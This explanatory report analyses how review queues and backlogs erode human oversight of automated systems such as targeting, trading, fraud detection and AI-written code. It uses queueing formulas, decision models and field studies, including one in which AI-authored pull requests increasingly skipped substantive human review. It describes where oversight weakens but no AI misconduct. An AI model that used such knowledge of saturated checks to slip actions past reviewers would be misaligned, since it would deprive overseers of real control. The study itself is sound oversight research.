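# Speed and Human Oversight in Automated Command Systems: Review Queues, Backlogs and Expedited Approval

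## What a review queue is and how backlogs form

In an automated command system, software detects, ranks or proposes actions, and people or other software authorise them and carry them out. Armed forces use such systems to nominate targets and to warn of incoming missiles. Trading firms use them to place orders, and banks use them to flag payments that look like fraud or money laundering. Many of these systems also generate alerts, which flag events or transactions for a person to examine. Many keep at least one person for review, which means examining a proposed action or an alert with real power to stop or change it. Software can often produce proposals faster than people can examine them. The backlog consists of the cases still awaiting a decision, and its growth follows the same arithmetic that planners use for factories and call centres.

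### One case, from detection to audit

A target nomination, for example, begins with a detection, when software compares drone video, intercepted signals and older records and scores a building above some threshold. The software then assembles a proposal containing a location, a recommended action, part of the data behind the score and perhaps a mark of urgency. The proposal waits in a queue until a reviewer opens it and approves it, rejects it, changes it or sends it to someone more senior. After an approval, a crew or another program carries out the strike. Days or months later, an auditor may reopen the record to check whether the decision was right and whether the software needs correcting.

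Review latency is the time from a case's arrival to its decision. It consists of waiting time and examination time. A reviewer who examines a case too quickly may overlook something in the evidence. When the wait is too long, even a careful reviewer is working from old information. For example, a reviewer who spends ten minutes carefully examining a case after a five-hour wait is still judging who was in the building five hours ago.

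*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer halt or override individual outputs before harm occurs. People in the systemic layer monitor aggregate results, often over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign the system. In the third layer, compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The reviewer of the target nomination works in the real-time layer, and the auditor works in one of the other two. Queues build up fastest in the real-time layer because every case there needs its own decision.

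### Approval, veto and review afterwards

A person can review a case at three points, which differ in what happens if nobody reviews it. Under approval before action, an unreviewed case does not go ahead. Under a time-limited veto, the system announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless somebody objects within a set time, such as a minute or an hour, so an unreviewed case goes ahead as if the reviewer had agreed. Under review afterwards, the system has already acted, so the reviewer can only repair what is repairable and change how the system treats later cases.

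The harm a backlog does depends on the type of review. It delays actions that need approval, and it lets actions through unexamined where the reviewer has only a veto. Where review comes afterwards, a backlog gives the system more time to repeat a mistake. If a system acts 100 times an hour and nobody looks at the results for a week, it will act 16,800 times before anyone can notice a fault.

Writers on AI governance have their own names for these arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "in the loop" for a person who must approve every decision, "on the loop" for one who watches the system run and steps in to handle exceptions, and "over the loop" for one who sets its goals and checks its overall results. It rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and the slowest, and warns that high volume turns it into rubber-stamping. It says over-the-loop control copes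 with volume but catches harm to individuals late. These terms match approval, veto and later review only roughly, because a person "on the loop" may hold a veto over every action or may see only the exceptions the software selects.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person watches and can stop, so a weapon can be subject to a human veto and still count as autonomous. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike, the Department of Defense requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase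 that sets no minimum time per case. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely conflate the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous categories. Saying that a system "has a human in the loop" therefore leaves unclear which kind of review the person performs.

### Measuring the quality of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right goal, but serious harm is rare and often comes to light late, so an organisation that wants to know how its reviewers are doing this month needs to measure the review work more directly.

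The central measure is the miss rate, the share of cases that reviewers passed out of those they should have stopped or escalated. A reviewer who rejects everything never misses, so we also need the rate of wrongful stops, which is the share of sound proposals that reviewers blocked. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad, and reviewers stop 80 of the bad ones and 45 of the 900 good ones. Their miss rate is 20% and their rate of wrongful stops is 5%. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. A bank analyst who reviews alerts passes a case by closing the alert rather than by approving an action, so a miss is a closed alert that deserved an investigation.

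Neither rate measures whether the reviewer's decision makes a difference. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. The first is causal power, which means that the person must have some action available that would avert the risk. The others are knowing what to do and when, being able to do it, and wanting to. A queue can remove causal power even if the reviewer keeps formal authority, since rejecting a missile launch after the missile has left changes nothing. A practical measure is the share of decisions that reach the system while it can still be stopped. Where that share is low, the reviewer is responsible for harm without the means to prevent it, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

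The last measure is how far people can undo an error. A bank can unfreeze an account within the day, and a trading firm can sell back what its software wrongly bought, usually at a cost, but nobody can take back a strike. A miss rate of 5% may therefore be tolerable for account freezes but indefensible for strikes. Even when people undo an action, some of its consequences may remain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents on long tasks, counts these separately as unrecovered effects and cost.

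### Utilisation, Little's law and the waiting-time formula

Five quantities describe a simple review queue. The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the number of cases that reach review per hour. The review rate, μ (mu), is the number one reviewer can clear per hour when continuously busy, so an average review takes 1/μ hours. Utilisation, ρ (rho), is the share of the reviewer's available time that arriving cases take up; with one reviewer, it equals λ/μ. L is the average number of cases in the system, including the one under review. W, the mean review latency, is the average time a case spends in the system.

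Under Little's law, L = λW, the average number of open cases (L) equals the arrival rate (λ) multiplied by the average time each case stays open (W). John Little published the proof in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (1961), for queues whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a simpler version that holds exactly over any finite period. It plots the number of open cases over time and takes the area under the curve, A, for a period of length T in which N cases arrive and leave. Then L is A/T, λ is N/T and W is A/N, so multiplying λ by W gives L. The same area gives both L and W because every case counted in the queue is also accumulating waiting time.

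Little's law is useful because it makes few assumptions. As Little points out, arrivals may be uneven through the day, and reviewers may take cases in any order. If the backlog is roughly steady, an office with 120 open cases and 40 arrivals a day has a mean latency of three days. If the backlog is growing, a calculation over the past month leaves out the time that open cases have yet to wait, so the true latency is longer than the result.

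Little's law does not say how long the wait will be for a given workload. For that one needs assumptions about randomness. The standard starting point, which the Eindhoven lecture notes *The M/M/1 system* set out, has one reviewer who takes cases in order, arrivals that come independently of one another at a constant average rate, and exponential review times. "Exponential" means that most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that the time a review has already taken gives no clue to how much longer it will last. An arriving case finds on average L cases ahead of it. Each needs another 1/μ hours on average, including the half-finished one, because of that lack of memory. The new case then needs 1/μ hours itself. So

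W = L/μ + 1/μ.

Putting λW in place of L and rearranging gives

W = 1/(μ − λ).

The mean latency depends on the gap between what the reviewer can clear and what arrives. As the gap closes, W grows without limit.

This happens before the reviewer is formally overloaded, because reviewers cannot save idle time for later. A reviewer who has no cases between nine and ten cannot use that free hour when six cases arrive at eleven. At 100% utilisation, the reviewer would need every one of those lost hours to keep up. Another set of Eindhoven notes, *Queueing models and some fundamental relations*, states that a queue can remain stable at 100% only if arrivals and review times contain no randomness.

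### A reviewer who clears two cases an hour

Let one reviewer need 30 minutes for an average case, so that μ is 2.

| Arrivals per hour (λ) | Utilisation (ρ) | Mean time to a decision (W) | Cases in the system (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 hour | 1 |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 hours | 4 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 hours | 19 |
| 4.0 | 200% | no stable value | grows by 2 every hour |

Going from 1.6 to 1.9 arrivals an hour adds less than a fifth to the workload and multiplies the latency by four. At 1.6 the reviewer still has nothing to do for a fifth of the day, and yet the average case waits two hours before anyone opens it. A manager who sees the idle time may well conclude that the desk can take more work. (These are long-run averages. A desk that starts the week empty at 95% utilisation takes a good while to build up 19 cases.)

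In this model, about one case in seven takes more than twice the mean time, which is more than 20 hours at 1.9 arrivals an hour. For a time-limited veto, this spread matters more than the mean. If the reviewer has one hour to veto each case and works through every case in order, about two thirds of the cases pass their deadline before she decides at 1.6 arrivals an hour, and about nine in ten do at 1.9. In those cases the action has already happened by the time she decides, even if she reviews each one conscientiously.

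At four arrivals an hour the formula no longer applies, and the backlog is simply arrivals minus decisions. An eight-hour shift ends with about 16 cases undecided, and the next case to arrive has eight hours of work ahead of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among system-level failures. To return to 80% utilisation at this arrival rate, the reviewer would have to clear five cases an hour, which would cut the mean review from 30 minutes to 12.

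### Uneven cases and bursts of arrivals

Real cases vary in length more or less than the exponential assumption allows, and Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula that separates out the effect. The mean wait before review begins is the product of three factors:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time.

The first factor measures congestion and the second measures variability, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. At 1.6 arrivals an hour, the congestion factor is 4. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, c would be 0 and the wait would be one hour. Exponential review times (c = 1) give the two-hour wait mentioned earlier. If most cases were quick but a few took half a day, so that c was 2, the wait would be five hours, even though the average review time and utilisation were the same. Variability lengthens the wait because a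 long review delays every case behind it, while a short one saves time only if another case is waiting.

Bartolucci and Vivo study people who check the output of AI tools, and they show how an average can mislead. In their illustrative calibration, a person needs one hour to do a task by hand, with little variation. AI assistance reduces the mean to 51 minutes. Checking a draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of tasks an error escapes the check and later requires long corrective work. At one task every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for the manual desk and 42 for the assisted one. The assisted desk has the shorter mean wait only above 0.76 tasks an hour, when the manual desk is close to its limit. These figures come from the model, and nobody has measured them in an office, but they show that the queue can get longer even when the time per case falls. Missed errors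 that return to the same desk are also new arrivals, so poor review lengthens the queue.

Bursts have the same effect. To account for them, Bartolucci and Vivo use the Kingman approximation, which replaces the 1 in the variability factor with a measure of how irregular the gaps between arrivals are. Suppose the reviewer who clears two cases an hour receives four an hour for three hours, and the rate then drops back to 1.6. The burst leaves about six extra cases, which the reviewer can reduce by only 0.4 an hour, so the desk needs about 15 hours to recover. In military and financial systems, bursts tend to come at the worst time, because an attack or a market panic sets off many detectors at once.

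### The four responses to overload

If λ cases arrive each hour and c reviewers each clear μ cases an hour, the backlog grows by λ − cμ cases an hour. An overloaded organisation can add reviewers, reduce the arrival rate, speed up each review, or let the excess cases wait or leave without a decision. Every other remedy is a version or a mixture of these four.

*Adding reviewers* maintains the standard of examination if the new reviewers are as good as the existing ones. If four proposals arrive each hour and each takes half an hour to review, a queue run at 80% utilisation needs two and a half reviewers, so in practice three. But reviewers cost money and need training, and a software update can double the number of proposals overnight.

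*Admitting fewer cases* means deciding which ones a person will never see. One reviewer at 80% utilisation can take 1.6 of the four, or 40%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a fixed cap on review hours, notes that if demand grows at a steady rate and review capacity does not, the admitted share has to shrink towards zero at a corresponding rate. If demand grows by half each year, the share falls by a third each year. Better software can ease this, but its accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, or about a third more cases for the first.

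*Letting cases wait or expire* is the default, and its effect depends on the rule for undecided cases. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, treats a queue at full utilisation as a failure and proposes four remedies: more operators, a different rule for what to escalate, an outright block on that class of action, or denial by default. When the queue is overloaded, denial by default causes wrongful stops, whereas a rule that lets actions proceed once the veto period expires allows some through unexamined, and some of those will be misses. *SARC* describes its arrangement as fail-safe, which is reasonable when inaction is harmless but less so when the proposed action is to intercept a missile.

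Reviewers can also respond to a backlog by *examining each case less*. This needs no budget or announcement, and they may start doing it without anyone deciding that they should. The effect depends on how many errors they would have caught in the lost minutes. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the share of catchable errors that survive a review of r hours is e^(−κr), where κ (kappa) is the reviewer's skill at verification. With κ at 2, one of their illustrative values, 37% of catchable errors survive a 30-minute review and 67% survive a 12-minute one. To do as well in 12 minutes, the reviewer would need a κ of 5, and so would have to find errors two and a half times as fast. A better display or a well-organised file might achieve some of that, so shorter reviews are not necessarily worse. But somebody has to show that reviewers are finding errors faster, and a target for cases per hour is not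 evidence of that.

### Evidence that speed has weakened a check

If the approval rate rises from 87.5% to 92% in a year when volume doubles, reviewers may be checking less carefully, or the software may be making better proposals. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 100 of them bad, reviewers approved 20 bad and 855 good ones, or 87.5%. If better software cuts the number of bad proposals to 40 and reviewers remain as accurate as before, they approve 8 bad and 912 good ones, or 92%. If the software stays the same but reviewers catch only 35 of the 100 bad proposals, they approve 65 bad and 855 good ones, which is also 92%. About eight times as many bad proposals get through with the less careful reviewers as with the better software.

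Telling them apart requires knowing which proposals were bad without relying on the reviewers' decisions. One way is to have a second team re-examine a random sample of approvals from scratch. This works poorly when bad proposals are rare. If one approval in 1,000 is wrong, an audit of 500 will more likely than not find nothing. The other way is to plant cases whose correct answer is already known. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking the catch rate on these seeded faults over time, along with the depth of the queue. It also recommends comparing the median review time with the decision window, and the rate at which reviewers override the machine with the machine's measured error rate. The last comparison helps interpret the approval rate because, by the paper's test, a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing.

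Reviewers' confidence is weak evidence that they are reviewing well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the faults.

A rising miss rate would still not show that speed was the cause. Busy hours often bring harder cases, as Bartolucci and Vivo note, and that may be why reviewers miss more during a surge. A more convincing test would give the same reviewers comparable cases under light and heavy load, preferably with the load assigned at random. It should also count wrongful stops. If these fall as misses rise, the reviewers have become more lenient. Otherwise, they have become worse at telling bad proposals from good ones. The count of misses should include bad proposals that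 a reviewer rejected only after the action was over, since those rejections came too late to prevent anything.

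## How reviewers' judgement changes as the queue grows

The drift-diffusion model is a simple psychological account of how people choose between two answers. In it, greater leniency and a reduced ability to tell bad proposals from good ones are separate changes with different causes.

### The drift-diffusion model

In the model, a person gathers evidence piece by piece. Each piece points a little towards one answer or the other. Because the pieces are noisy, the running total wanders, though on average it drifts towards the right answer. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold on either side. The drift rate, A, is the average speed at which evidence builds up, which depends on how clear the case is and how skilled the person is. The noise is c (a different c from the one in the queue formulas), and a is the distance from the starting point to each threshold. For a person who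 starts midway between the two thresholds,

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2Aa/c²))

mean decision time = (a/A) × tanh(Aa/c²),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs from 0 towards 1.

Suppose A is 0.5 and c is 1. A person with a threshold of 2 is wrong 12% of the time and takes 3.05 units of time on average. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the average time by about 70%, to 0.92 units, and raises the error rate to 27%. The threshold sets how sure a person must be before answering. Someone who at first thinks both answers equally likely is 88% sure on reaching a threshold of 2 and 73% sure on reaching a threshold of 1.

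The error rate is also 27% if the reviewer doesn't hurry but the cases become harder, with the threshold still at 2 and A down to 0.25. The mean time, however, rises to 3.7 units. At least in the model, an investigator who knows both the error rate and the examination time can therefore tell haste from harder cases.

Applying the model to case review is an analogy. Psychologists built it for quick perceptual choices, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right, whereas a bank analyst chooses which documents to read, can phone a colleague, and may find a single record that settles the case. The percentages above follow from the chosen values of A and c, so they shouldn't be expected to match results at a real fraud desk.

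### What an ideal reviewer would do

Some loss of accuracy is the right response to a queue, since every extra minute on one case delays all the cases behind it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) analyses a service provider who runs a series of imperfect tests on one customer while others arrive. She should keep testing as long as her belief about the customer lies within a certain interval. Under certain further conditions, this interval should shrink as the queue lengthens and as tests on the same customer add up. In the numbers above, a reviewer might keep checking while she puts the chance that a proposal is bad between 12% and 88% if few cases are waiting, but only between 27% and 73% if many are.

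So even an ideal reviewer makes more mistakes when she is busy, and a rise in the miss rate during a surge does not prove bad judgement. How many more mistakes she should accept depends on how bad an hour's delay is compared with each kind of error, and somebody has to decide that. If wrongly approving a strike is far worse than delaying one, she should keep checking a proposal even when there is only a small chance that it is bad.

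Alizamir and colleagues show that congestion can also justify a decision that goes against the result of a check. Suppose that 15% of proposals are bad, and that a reviewer with few cases waiting orders a check that is right two times out of three. Many new cases arrive while she waits for the result. The check then marks the proposal as bad, which raises the probability that it is bad to 26%. With a short queue, she would investigate further. With a long one, 26% lies outside the narrower interval in which further investigation is justified, and she should approve the proposal even though her only check marked it as bad. An auditor who later read the file would probably call the decision negligent.

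An operator can also divide her time in advance. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, consider an operator who watches camera feeds and decides whether each one shows a certain feature. They assume that f(t), the chance of a right answer after t minutes, follows an S-shaped curve that stays low up to a critical time, climbs steeply and then levels off. If N identical cases have to share a period of T minutes, the operator should find the number m that makes m × f(T/m) largest, divide the time equally among m cases, and drop the others.

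Suppose, for example, that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a case gets it right with probability f(t) = 1/(1 + exp(5 − t/3)), which reaches 50% at 15 minutes, and has two hours for ten cases. Spending 12 minutes on each case yields about 2.7 right answers on average. Spending 20 minutes on each of six cases and no time on the other four yields about 5.

This advice depends on the S-shaped curve. If accuracy instead rises fastest in the first minutes and ever more slowly after that, Srivastava and colleagues' answer is to give every case the same time. Bartolucci and Vivo's curve for the errors that survive a review implies this second pattern. With a verification skill κ of 2 and one error in each case, ten reviews of twelve minutes catch 3.3 errors, while six reviews of twenty minutes catch 2.9. Whether an overloaded desk should review every case briefly or drop some therefore depends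 on how its reviewers' accuracy rises with time, which an organisation could measure by planting known faults and varying the time allowed.

Srivastava and colleagues next assume that each waiting case loses value at a constant rate. The operator should stay with a case until the accuracy she gains from one more minute no longer exceeds the value that all the undecided cases lose in that minute. In a fixed batch, the first case gets the least time and the last gets the most. As the total loss per minute rises, the best time per case shrinks to a critical value and then drops abruptly to zero. On the S-shaped curve in the example, the critical value is about 20 minutes, so a twelve-minute review is never the best choice, however long the backlog. Right answers earn credit in the model and wrong ones carry no penalty, but it leaves out what happens to a dropped case, which a real system will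 either block or let through.

*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) includes fatigue in its model of a human operator. The operator, who might be screening luggage at an airport, can rest, skip a case, or handle it with normal or high care. High care earns a greater reward but takes longer and tires her faster. A single number, called her cognitive state, represents her stress, workload and fatigue. She works fastest when this number is at a middle level, because boredom slows her down below that level and strain does so above it.

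The best action in this model depends on both her cognitive state and the queue, and high care is not always best. Under conditions that Gupta and Srivastava derive, each cognitive state has its own queue lengths at which she should switch from one level of care to another. They intend a decision support system to recommend the level after estimating her state from brain-wave or eye-tracking measurements, though they assume in their analysis that the system has her exact state. They add that a designer should ideally control arrivals so that skipping is never the best choice.

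### People adjust too little to the queue

Kremer and de Véricourt (2023), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, tested a model of this type in the laboratory. Their subjects could gather more information about a case before deciding, which improved accuracy but could take time and let other cases pile up. The model gives the best point to stop gathering information for every state of the queue, so the experimenters could compare each subject's choices with the best ones.

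Subjects stopped testing too early when the queue was short and another test added little to congestion costs, and too late when the queue was long. With a long queue, the best policy was sometimes to decide without testing or before a test's results came back, but subjects did this too rarely. Their accuracy was lower and their congestion costs higher than under the best policy. Kremer and de Véricourt conclude that people are insufficiently sensitive to congestion. One bias the paper discusses is task completion bias, the tendency to finish what one has already begun.

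When the queue was long, the subjects tested more than the best rule called for, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a backlog simply made people hasty. They may still have sped up as cases accumulated, but not by enough. The experiment suggests that part of the damage during busy periods comes from reviewers being too thorough, and that some misses occur in quiet hours, when reviewers have no reason to rush.

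Excessive thoroughness does the most harm when proposals go ahead unless the reviewer vetoes them in time. Suppose ten bad proposals arrive at once and will go ahead in an hour unless vetoed. On Bartolucci and Vivo's curve, again with κ at 2, a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each examines two in time and stops 1.3 on average. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each examines five and stops 1.6. The slower reviewer stops a larger share of the proposals she examines, but fewer in total.

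In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the costs, and no supervisor presses subjects to clear a backlog. A professional with a daily quota may err in the opposite direction, so the field evidence below matters as much as the experiment.

### Starting from the machine's answer

A reviewer in an automated command system usually starts closer to one threshold than the other, because the software has already recommended an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The drift-diffusion model can represent the first of these tendencies as a starting point closer to approval. The following figures are for a reviewer who starts half a unit closer to approval, with A kept at 0.5 and c at 1.

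| Threshold | Starting point | Bad proposals passed | Good proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | midway | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | closer to approval | 21% | 6% |
| 1 | midway | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | closer to approval | 54% | 10% |

The same trust in the machine raises the miss rate much more when the reviewer is hurrying, by 27 percentage points at the lower threshold compared with 9 at the higher one. When reviewers have this trust, haste raises wrongful stops only from 6% to 10% but misses from 21% to 54%, so anyone monitoring only wrongful stops would see little of its effect. These are predictions from a model, and testing them requires an experiment that varies the machine's advice and the time allowed independently.

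A reviewer who starts out close to approval, or who approves cases unread, may be responding to software that is usually right rather than showing bias. If 90% of proposals are good and wrongly approving a proposal is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a reviewer who needs to be only 88% sure has no reason to open the file. To get her to read it, the organisation has to require more certainty for approval than for rejection.

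In experiments published in 1996, Mosier and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, rely on this result to predict that staff will try harder to understand AI-written work if an auditor may question them about it. The effect presumably depends on what people are accountable for, and a target of cases per hour makes them accountable for speed.

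Reliance can also lower A, the rate at which a person picks up evidence. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster on average. Code review requires reading code and finding faults in it, so a team that relies on AI for its own work may be less skilled at checking the work of others.

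### Patent examiners with less time per application

The United States patent office provides unusually good field evidence on examination time. Its examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman (2017), but each promotion cuts the allotted time by 10 to 15%, until the most senior examiners have about half the hours of the most junior. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions, comparing each examiner with herself at different ranks.

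Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after promotions that cut their examination time. The additional patents were of below-average quality. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), the data covered 1.4 million applications, and examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7. The two researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

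When examiners had less time, they granted more patents rather than making more mistakes in both directions, probably because granting is the default. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner must find and state a reason to reject it. If she runs out of time before finding one, she grants the patent. Where a proposal fails unless somebody makes the case for it, the same shortage of time should lead reviewers to wrongly reject more proposals.

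Promoted examiners have more experience as well as less time, and they may grant more patents because they recognise good applications sooner. But experience would not explain why the additional patents were worse than average, so the shortage of time is the better explanation. The estimate for doubled examination time is less secure because it extrapolates to a change the office has never made. The examiners were also working to a fixed time allotment, not responding to a growing queue, so the study shows how having less time affects judgement but not how much a backlog leads reviewers to take less time.

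### Hospital staff under load

In hospitals, load varies from day to day. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) studied records of about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients and over 17,000 requests to move patients within the building at a large American teaching hospital. When load in the surgical unit was 10% higher, patients' stays were about two days shorter, or roughly 20%. When load on the transport staff was 20% higher, they completed each journey half a minute faster, compared with an average journey time of 13 minutes.

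Kc and Terwiesch included transport staff because a busy surgical unit can shorten a stay by sending the patient home too soon, whereas a porter has to complete the trip. Transport staff were slightly faster under high load, which suggests that people do work somewhat faster when busy. Surgical stays shortened much more, which could also reflect premature discharge. High load was associated with early discharge, which was associated with a small increase in mortality.

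The faster pace did not last. After a week in which load was 1% above average, surgical patients stayed almost six hours longer. Kc and Terwiesch define overwork as load above the expected level over a period, and a 10% increase in it came with a 2% increase in the risk of death. These are associations from a single hospital, though the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

This kind of fatigue makes recovery from a burst slower than the simple queue model predicts. The reviewer in the earlier example, who needed 15 hours to recover, would need 30 if tiredness cut her pace by a tenth.

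A later study of several hospitals, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, describes the relation between occupancy and length of stay as N-shaped. As a hospital fills up, stays first lengthen, then shorten as staff speed up, then lengthen again once staff can no longer make up for the load by working harder. A manager who saw only the middle stage would wrongly conclude that staff always speed up as the load grows.

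Length of stay only roughly measures the time someone spends on a judgement. Deciding whether to admit an emergency patient or send them home is more like review, since one person decides each case and can err in either direction. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2020), in *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, examined over 350,000 visits to an emergency department and found that physicians made more errors in this decision when the department was congested. As with the ideal reviewer, it may have been reasonable to accept some of those errors in order to see the next patient sooner.

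### Code review after output doubled

Software development is now a clear example of a growing review queue, because AI tools write code faster than developers can read it. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which other developers review before somebody merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

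By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of human reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

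As the queue grew, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. After allowing for size, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging or closing. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

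This looks more like Srivastava's operator, who gives some cases their full time and drops the rest, than like a uniform loss of care. Here, though, dropped cases were often approved. Reviewers can approve without comment after a careful reading, so the count of silent approvals overstates the neglect by an unknown amount. The company's overall delays eventually shrank, but He and colleagues attribute this to pull requests that bypassed substantive human review, since the queue for such review never regained its earlier speed.

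Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code had such pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. Comment rates can fall for harmless reasons, such as wordier code, so these figures are stronger evidence of lighter review than of worse review.

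At the company in He and colleagues' study, the usual measures gave little sign of trouble. The merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%. Developers undo a merged mistake by reverting it, and the share of pull requests that did this declined slightly. Developers also did not have to repair AI-authored changes unusually often. In the week after merging one, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem simply to have been busier.

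He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the silent approvals had let through many changes that broke the product within days, developers would have had to undo them, and the revert rate would have risen. The merge rate is weaker evidence, because a lenient reviewer merges more.

A flat revert rate cannot show that reviewers were catching as many faults as before, because it counts only the faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Suppose 1,000 pull requests a month introduce 20 serious faults, and developers notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 1%. Volume then rises to 3,100 a month, and the share of pull requests with a serious fault doubles, which gives 124 faults. If developers now read less of the code and notice only a quarter of these, they revert 31, and the rate is still 1%. The number of faults left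 in the product each month has risen from 10 to 93. He and colleagues warn that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that the company may have used AI for safer changes.

Even if there really was no harm, that would be partly because this company could test a change automatically before release and undo it afterwards. Review was therefore seldom the last chance to catch a fault.

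## Expedited review and how cases come to skip checks

The reviewers at that company chose for themselves which changes to approve without comment. Many organisations also have an official procedure, called expedited review, for cases that somebody has labelled urgent. It can move a case ahead of others, remove some of the checks on it, or do both. A reviewer can still examine everything in a case that has only been moved ahead, but she is more likely to miss a fault if a check has been removed.

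### Moving urgent cases to the front

Suppose one reviewer handles both urgent and routine cases. She finishes each review she starts, then takes the oldest urgent case, or a routine one if no urgent case is waiting. Urgent cases take up a share ρ₁ of her time, and all cases together take up a share ρ. W₀ is the average time a new case waits for the review in progress to finish, counting zero if she is free.

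An urgent case has to wait for the review in progress and for the urgent cases already in line. By Little's law, the average number in line is the urgent arrival rate times the urgent wait, so the work they represent is ρ₁ times the urgent wait. The urgent wait is therefore W₀ plus ρ₁ times itself, which gives

urgent wait = W₀/(1 − ρ₁).

A routine case has to wait for every case already in line, and then for any urgent case that arrives before its turn comes. The same reasoning gives

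routine wait = W₀/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)).

Both formulas give the wait before review begins. If reviews take 30 minutes on average, with the exponential spread assumed earlier, and 1.8 cases arrive each hour, utilisation is 90%. A new case then has a 90% chance of finding the reviewer busy, in which case the current review has an average of 30 minutes left, so W₀ is 0.9 × 30 = 27 minutes.

| Share of cases labelled urgent | Urgent wait | Routine wait | Average wait |
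|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 10% | 30 minutes | 4.9 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 50% | 49 minutes | 8.2 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours | 16 hours | 4.5 hours |
| all | 4.5 hours | – | 4.5 hours |

The average wait is the same in every row because the reviewer still needs 30 minutes per case and works the same hours. Reordering the queue shortens the wait for some cases and lengthens it for others. When only a tenth of cases are urgent, this is worthwhile, since each urgent case waits four hours less and each routine case waits less than half an hour longer.

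Giving urgent cases priority can also hide an overload from a manager who tracks only those cases. If four cases an hour reach the same reviewer and a tenth are urgent, the urgent ones wait about 38 minutes however long the overload lasts, while the routine backlog grows by two cases every hour.

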